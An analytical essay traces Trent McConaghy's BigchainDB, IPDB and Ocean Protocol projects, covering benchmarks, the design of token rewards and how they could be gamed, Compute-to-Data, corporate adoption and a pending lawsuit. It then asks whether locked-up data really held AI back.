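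To find the cause, Ge and colleagues gave Veritas the same database as BigchainDB, and it slowed down by at most 22 per cent. They then found that BigchainDB spent 38 per cent of its time validating transactions. It checked them one at a time for duplicates, both in the queue in memory and in the database on disk. A version that validates transactions in parallel reached 174 a second, no better than the standard one. So most of the gap came from how BigchainDB's programmers had written the validation, and better code might have closed much of it.

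All the nodes in the test ran on one large machine, so messages between them didn't have to cross the internet. A network spread over several countries would behave differently. The test also used the second design, so it can't show how fast the first one was. Still, 175 is far below a million, and less than 1/500 of the low end of the range McConaghy had set for a planetary database.

At 175 transactions a second, a network can record about 15 million a day, or 150 times what the photo marketplace needed. A developer who wanted to log a million sensor readings one at a time would wait about an hour and a half, but could instead combine them in a Merkle tree and record a single entry. BigchainDB was fast enough for audit trails but too slow for McConaghy's more ambitious idea, a public utility on which everyone would record and trade data.

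### Pick two

McConaghy called his framework for such compromises the DCS triangle, for decentralisation, consistency and scale. He observed that existing systems fully achieved two of these but not all three. Under the framework's strict definitions, a fully decentralised network lets anyone join as a validating node. In a consistent network, all nodes see the same data at the same time; otherwise, an owner could spend the same token twice. Scale means handling at least 100,000 transactions a second, the planetary standard.

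Bitcoin has the first two but is slow. A large company's distributed database has the last two, but the company controls it. McConaghy also allowed for a weaker, lower-case "d", for networks in which several organisations share control but run a fixed set of servers. He put BigchainDB in this category and accepted that it had given up open membership. A consortium loses little by this, since banks that share a ledger don't want strangers to run it.

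He treated the triangle as an engineering trade-off that a better design might overcome, not as a law. Tao Effect (2018), in *The DCS Theorem*, reported finding the triangle independently of McConaghy and announced a proof of it based on probability. According to *Trends in Development of Databases and Blockchain* (2020), the theorem defines decentralisation as having no trusted party in control, and hence no single point of failure. Four servers with four owners could meet that definition even if nobody else may join, so a proof that uses it doesn't settle the trade-off as McConaghy meant it. *Trends in Development* conjectures that a system could have all three properties if each is relaxed somewhat.

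McConaghy seems to have had the better view. When Ge and colleagues enlarged the Tendermint version of Veritas from 4 nodes to 32, it slowed from 1,722 transactions a second to 292, and at 64 nodes it stopped working. In Tendermint the number of messages can grow with the cube of the number of nodes, so eight times the nodes may mean 512 times the messages. But the messages grow this quickly because every node votes on every block. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025), a survey of these trade-offs, says that spreading influence more widely can add to the overhead *if* more nodes have to take part in each decision. The blockchain Algorand avoids this by drawing a random committee for each block. Such designs have their own weaknesses, but they show that open membership doesn't have to slow a network as much as it slows Bitcoin.

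### What happened to IPDB

A fast database with a closed membership can still serve the public if the members are trustworthy and let everyone use it. The Interplanetary Database (IPDB) was meant to work this way. Lohkamp (2016) explained the plan in *OuiShare as IPDB Caretaker*, hoping that OuiShare, a network of people interested in the sharing economy, would join. IPDB was to be a non-profit association whose member organisations, called caretakers, would run the nodes, elect the board and vote on new caretakers. Most people would use the database for free, while heavy users would pay enough to cover the costs.

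One OuiShare member asked who would run the node and whether they would have to pay for the server. Lohkamp answered that it would cost nothing at first and that the business model was still open. For the time being, OuiShare only had to let IPDB list it as a caretaker; running a node would come later. The members liked the idea, and the first caretakers' meeting was set for October 2016 in Berlin. Agreeing to be listed was easy, but shared control of a network depends on organisations running and guarding their nodes year after year, which costs money.

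IPDB didn't become the planetary utility that McConaghy had described. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Shared Planetary-Scale Database for a Data Marketplace*, he presents "IPDB running BigchainDB" as the technical groundwork for a data marketplace, which he and his colleagues worked on from 2017 as Ocean Protocol. The IPDB association survived in a different role. IPDB's *Introducing The Blockchain Storage Extension* says that it oversees Planetmint, a later offshoot of BigchainDB, and it offers separate public or private networks that groups can set up for themselves, which is the consortium version of the idea rather than the planetary one.

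BigchainDB is no longer under active development. The *bigchaindb* page on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists 3,390 code changes by 81 people over about ten years, but none in the last year it covers. There are 170 open issues. The latest release listed in Safety's *Bigchaindb* is still 2.2.2, which Ge and colleagues tested. Its standard installation uses Python 3.6, which stopped getting security fixes in 2021. Anyone can still download and run the software, but a consortium that wanted to keep an audit trail on it for the next decade would have to take over its maintenance.

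## Ocean and the attempt to get data shared by paying for it

In his 2016 essay, McConaghy expected data silos to open if their owners saw enough up-front benefit. In 2017 he tried to make that benefit financial, through a market connecting companies that had data with AI start-ups that needed it. He told the International Business Times that companies left data unused because they didn't know how to price it or handle privacy. His main example was self-driving cars. He thought the algorithms would be safe enough with a lot more data, but he doubted that carmakers would "hug and sing Kumbaya" and give it to one another.

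### Toyota, DEX and a layer under many markets

McConaghy's team and the Toyota Research Institute announced their prototype market for driving data in May 2017. The prototype showed that the software could be built, although zero-knowledge proofs had turned out too slow to protect the data in industrial use. It couldn't show whether rival carmakers would sell their data through the market.

The most direct support for the idea that firms held back because of concerns about control comes from DEX, a start-up in Singapore. It had run a centralised data market for a few years, but by 2017 its growth had stalled. According to McConaghy in Brave New Coin, customers were worried about who controlled the data, and DEX's chief executive, Chirdeep Chhabra, came to him for a decentralised alternative. But this is one company's explanation of its own slow growth, retold by a partner who was building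 the alternative. Customers may also have meant control over who could read and resell the data, which a shared record doesn't provide.

McConaghy and his partners first considered building a single decentralised market, then decided to build Ocean Protocol, a layer beneath many markets. He compared it with Sabre, the system that supplies flight listings to travel agencies. Ocean would keep one list of datasets, owners and terms, and thousands of marketplaces could draw on it. This would help new data markets, which usually attract few buyers because they have few sellers. The comparison is imperfect because a seat on a given flight is much the same whoever sells it, while two sets of driving data can differ in sensors, labels, weather and legal terms.

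### The reward rule

In *Token Engineering Pt III*, McConaghy recalls that his team began designing Ocean in May 2017 with a decentralised marketplace, but found that it neither helped the data commons nor needed its own token. They started again from a written goal of maximising the supply of relevant AI data and services, both free and priced.

No formula can measure whether data is good, so they wanted users to bet on it. A user would stake tokens on a dataset, meaning lock them up as a bet that it would be popular, and would earn new tokens only by also delivering the data when people asked for it. Enevoldsen (2018), in *Data, AI and Tokens*, gives the rule, which in simplified notation is:

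E(R) ∝ log₁₀(S) × log₁₀(D) × T × r

S is the user's stake in the dataset, D is the number of downloads, and T is the number of tokens the network issues in the period. The ratio r, which can't exceed 1, compares how much data the user has served with how much they have downloaded. E(R) is an expected reward because Ocean planned to use a kind of lottery, as Bitcoin does, in which a higher score meant a better chance of winning.

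T is the same for everyone, so the other terms determine a user's score. At a ratio of 1, a stake of 100 tokens on a dataset with 1,000 downloads scores 2 × 3 = 6. A stake of 1,000 tokens scores 3 × 3 = 9, so ten times the stake earns only 50 per cent more. If all the scores in the period total 600, the smaller staker can expect 1 per cent of the new tokens and the larger one 1.5 per cent. A stake of any size on a dataset with a single download scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

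Rewards under the rule don't depend on price, so a university that gave its data away could earn as much as a company that charged. Ocean planned to fund a commons this way, alongside its markets. The rewards were to be newly issued tokens, which dilute the ones people already hold, so token holders would have paid for the commons. The rewards would have been worth something only while others wanted the token.

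It was also open to cheating. Suppose a user stakes 100 tokens on a poor dataset that ten people have downloaded, for a score of 2 × 1 = 2. She writes a script that downloads it another 990 times, and her score rises to 6. The ratio is meant to stop this. If ten users hold copies and share the requests equally, she has served 100 downloads and made 990, so her ratio is about 0.1 and her score drops to 0.6, which is lower than before she ran the script.

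But if she is the only person serving the file, she has served every download she made, and the ratio stays at 1. She can also run the script from a second account that has no stake and so no reward to lose. Because of the logarithms, splitting her tokens across accounts also raises her total score. One account with 1,000 tokens scores 9, while ten accounts with 100 tokens apiece score a total of 60.

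McConaghy's design therefore included a registry of approved participants, and token holders would stake tokens on who should be admitted. The reward rule could be no more reliable than this registry. Researchers are still working on the problem. *An adversarially robust data market for spatial, crowd-sourced data* (2025) proposes a market that resists fake accounts and poisoned data, and uses an automotive case to calculate how much cheating the market can withstand.

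By 2022, Ocean was rewarding people for staking on datasets with a high "data consume volume", roughly the money buyers spent on them. Free datasets have no sales to count, so the rewards no longer did much to encourage a data commons. Sellers could still inflate the volume by buying their own datasets, since they got the price back, less fees.

### Licences that people can trade

The design changed in other ways too. In its technical white paper, the Ocean Protocol Foundation (2022) describes two kinds of token on Ethereum. A data NFT is a unique token that represents the copyright or exclusive rights in a dataset. A datatoken is a licence to use it, and all the datatokens for one dataset are interchangeable. The foundation compares the NFT to a master tape and the datatoken to a CD. Ocean introduced datatokens in 2020 and data NFTs in 2022. A sale works like this:

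1. The publisher leaves the file where it is, for example on a rented Amazon server, and puts its web address on the blockchain in encrypted form.
2. The publisher creates the data NFT and as many datatokens as it wants to sell.
3. The buyer pays for one datatoken and sends it to a program, called a Provider, that the publisher runs.
4. The Provider decrypts the address and delivers the file.

Datatokens improve on passwords, which a customer can share with any number of people. The blockchain records who holds each datatoken, so nobody can spend the same one twice. After step 4, however, the buyer has an ordinary file and can copy it freely, as with a CD. The buyer also depends on the publisher, or a third party hired to run the Provider, to keep the file online. If a third party runs the Provider, it also holds the decryption key.

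These steps don't prove that the publisher owns the data. Ocean Market, the foundation's own marketplace, handles complaints through a process called purgatory. When someone sends a takedown request, the foundation can add the dataset and the account that published it to a public list, which restricts what they can do on the site. In the white paper's sample entry, the reason is "stolen data". The foundation has discretion over whether the account may leave purgatory. The process is modelled on that of GitHub, the code-sharing site. It seems sensible, but it puts an identifiable organisation back in charge of disputes. Other marketplaces on the same network can ignore the list.

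Buyers face an older problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. They can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Descriptions, samples and other people's stakes help somewhat. But a carmaker that already has a million hours of motorway driving needs to know whether a dataset contains the rare cases missing from its own data, and it can't learn that from stakes, which reflect how popular other people expect the dataset to be.

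### Sending the algorithm to the data

Ocean's best answer to copying is Compute-to-Data, which it introduced in 2020. With it, a hospital can keep its scans on its own machines. A start-up buys a datatoken and submits a training program, which the hospital inspects, approves and runs where the scans are stored. The start-up gets back the trained model, or only the model's predictions if the hospital prefers to keep the model too. Several hospitals can also train one model across all their sites without pooling their scans, which is called federated learning.

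This deals with an objection that shared control leaves unanswered, that a rival who can train on your data can also read it. The hospital still has to judge whether the program leaks patient records. The white paper leaves that judgement to the data owner and suggests releasing only models with a low risk of leakage, such as linear models and small neural networks. Larger models do leak, and in 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text, word for word, from OpenAI's GPT-2.

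The arrangement makes Arrow's problem worse, because the start-up can't check the scans for wrong labels before or after paying. It must also trust that the hospital ran the program on the real scans. The foundation says that Compute-to-Data proves programs ran properly, but they run in standard server software that the seller or a hired host controls. A blockchain entry can show that someone ordered and paid for the job. Proving that the job was done correctly requires the same heavy computation that makes proofs of training impractical.

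### Who used it?

Mercedes-Benz was the best-known adopter. According to OODA Loop's *The Future of AI and Blockchain-based Data Accessibility, Exchanges and Marketplaces*, Ocean delivered a pilot to Daimler South East Asia, and Mercedes-Benz then built Acentrik, a data marketplace for companies, by adapting Ocean Market's code. A European project for sharing energy data also chose Ocean's software. So serious organisations found the tools good enough to build on, which was not true of most blockchain projects of the period. But OODA Loop gives no sales or volumes for Acentrik, and its launch alone doesn't show that companies traded much data on it.

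According to the white paper, corporate users often asked how to limit who could browse or download data, for example to accredited medical researchers in the EU. Ocean added permissions based on a user's role, and the operator of each marketplace runs the server that enforces them. These companies apparently wanted tighter control by somebody they could identify at least as much as they wanted decentralized control.

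In 2023 McConaghy told Wilser, "We haven't been able to build much AI stuff directly yet." Building the marketplace had taken five years, and in a blog post of the time Ocean called decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains) its "most promising and mature vertical". McConaghy said that with the market and incentives in place, he could get back to AI.

Ocean's AI product that followed, Predictoor, was for finance, and it launched in late 2023, according to the Ocean Protocol Foundation's timeline. Participants run models that forecast cryptocurrency prices, and traders buy the forecasts, which Digital Money Box's *Predictoor* says come every five minutes. The choice makes sense, because a price forecast avoids most of the difficulties of selling a dataset. A copied forecast is worthless within minutes, the price soon shows whether it was right, and it was clearly made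 by whoever ran the model. But selling forecasts doesn't open up siloed data such as a hospital's scans, which have none of these advantages.

In September 2026, Coin Bureau, a cryptocurrency review site that may earn commissions from its links, listed Ocean's current products as including Ocean Market, Predictoor and a network for renting computing power. It reported that "data farming", the programme meant to encourage the supply of data, paid rewards of 500 USDC a week. USDC is a token pegged to the dollar, so that is about $26,000 a year for the whole network.

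Ocean had once set aside far more for rewards, and what happened to those tokens is now the subject of a lawsuit. In March 2024 Ocean joined two other blockchain AI projects, Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, whose members agreed to merge their tokens into Fetch.ai's FET. Holders had converted about 81 per cent of all OCEAN tokens by October 2025, when Ocean left, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Ocean said it wanted independent funding and control over its token's supply. On 4 November Fetch.ai's company and three token holders filed a class action in New York against the foundation, two related entities, Bruce Pon, McConaghy and Christina Pon. The complaint, as summarised in CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, alleges that the defendants promised hundreds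 of millions of OCEAN tokens to the community as rewards, converted 661 million of them into 286 million FET, and sold about 263 million FET, depressing the price. The foundation's lawyer, Preston Byrne, called it "a very strange lawsuit" that seemed designed for social media and said the foundation would respond vigorously. In February 2026 the co-founders and an associated organisation asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany or over the decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025). Law360's coverage lists no later step, and the allegations remain unproven.

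### Was locked-up data the bottleneck?

Large AI developers meanwhile found other ways to get data. For language models they mostly scraped the public web, which had never been in a silo, and some took books from pirate libraries. *Kadrey v Meta request for additional discovery* (2026), filed by authors who are suing Meta, recounts that in November 2025 the company disclosed "newly identified" information about further downloading by another employee from one such library, LibGen. If that account is right, then more than two years into a lawsuit about what its staff had collected, Meta still did not know everything they had taken. This seems to support McConaghy's case for keeping provenance records more than his case for a market.

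Anthropic also downloaded pirated books, and it bought millions of printed ones, which it cut up and scanned. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Bishop (2026), in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, asked the court to withhold approval until it had established who belonged to the class. McConaghy wanted a global registry that could be used to work out whom to pay. The lawyers already had a registry to start from, since the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, but membership of the class was still disputed.

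Developers who did pay in advance usually dealt directly with large owners of data. In 2025, for example, Amazon licensed articles from The New York Times, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. Two companies with good lawyers can make such a deal without a token or a shared record. Developers also began to make their own training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1 model partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, then generated about 600,000 worked solutions for further training.

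McConaghy was right that data was valuable and that its owners would want to be paid, but he seems to have been wrong that the data in corporate silos was what held AI back, at least for language models. His favourite example, self-driving cars, also turned out differently. Waymo, Google's sister company, relied on its own test fleet and simulations rather than on data pooled by carmakers, and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

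Defenders of data markets can reply that scraping reaches only what people have published. Allison Duettmann told Wilser that health and financial information are "two data sources that we cannot touch". Scraping also misses factory logs, unpublished drug tests and most of the records a carmaker keeps. Synthetic data doesn't easily fill this gap, because a model can't work out from first principles how 10,000 particular patients responded to a drug. Ali Yahya adds that ordinary people hold useful data, such as recordings of their own driving, and would contribute it only for a reward.

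I find no good reason to doubt that this data is locked away.

The data's owners hold it back mostly because they worry about privacy law, patients' consent and helping competitors, and payment alone removes none of these worries. Sending the algorithm to the data does help, and it works without a market. In 2020 the OpenSAFELY project let British researchers study Covid deaths among 17 million adults by running their code where the patients' records were already stored. The project published a log of the code they ran and used no blockchain.

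The closest thing to McConaghy's consortium of rivals was MELLODDY, a project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained shared models on their confidential test results between 2019 and 2022. Each company kept its data on its own systems, and a private blockchain recorded the operations. The companies' predictions improved modestly. They had shared control and an audit trail, as McConaghy had recommended in 2016, but they joined to get a better model, and nobody sold any data.
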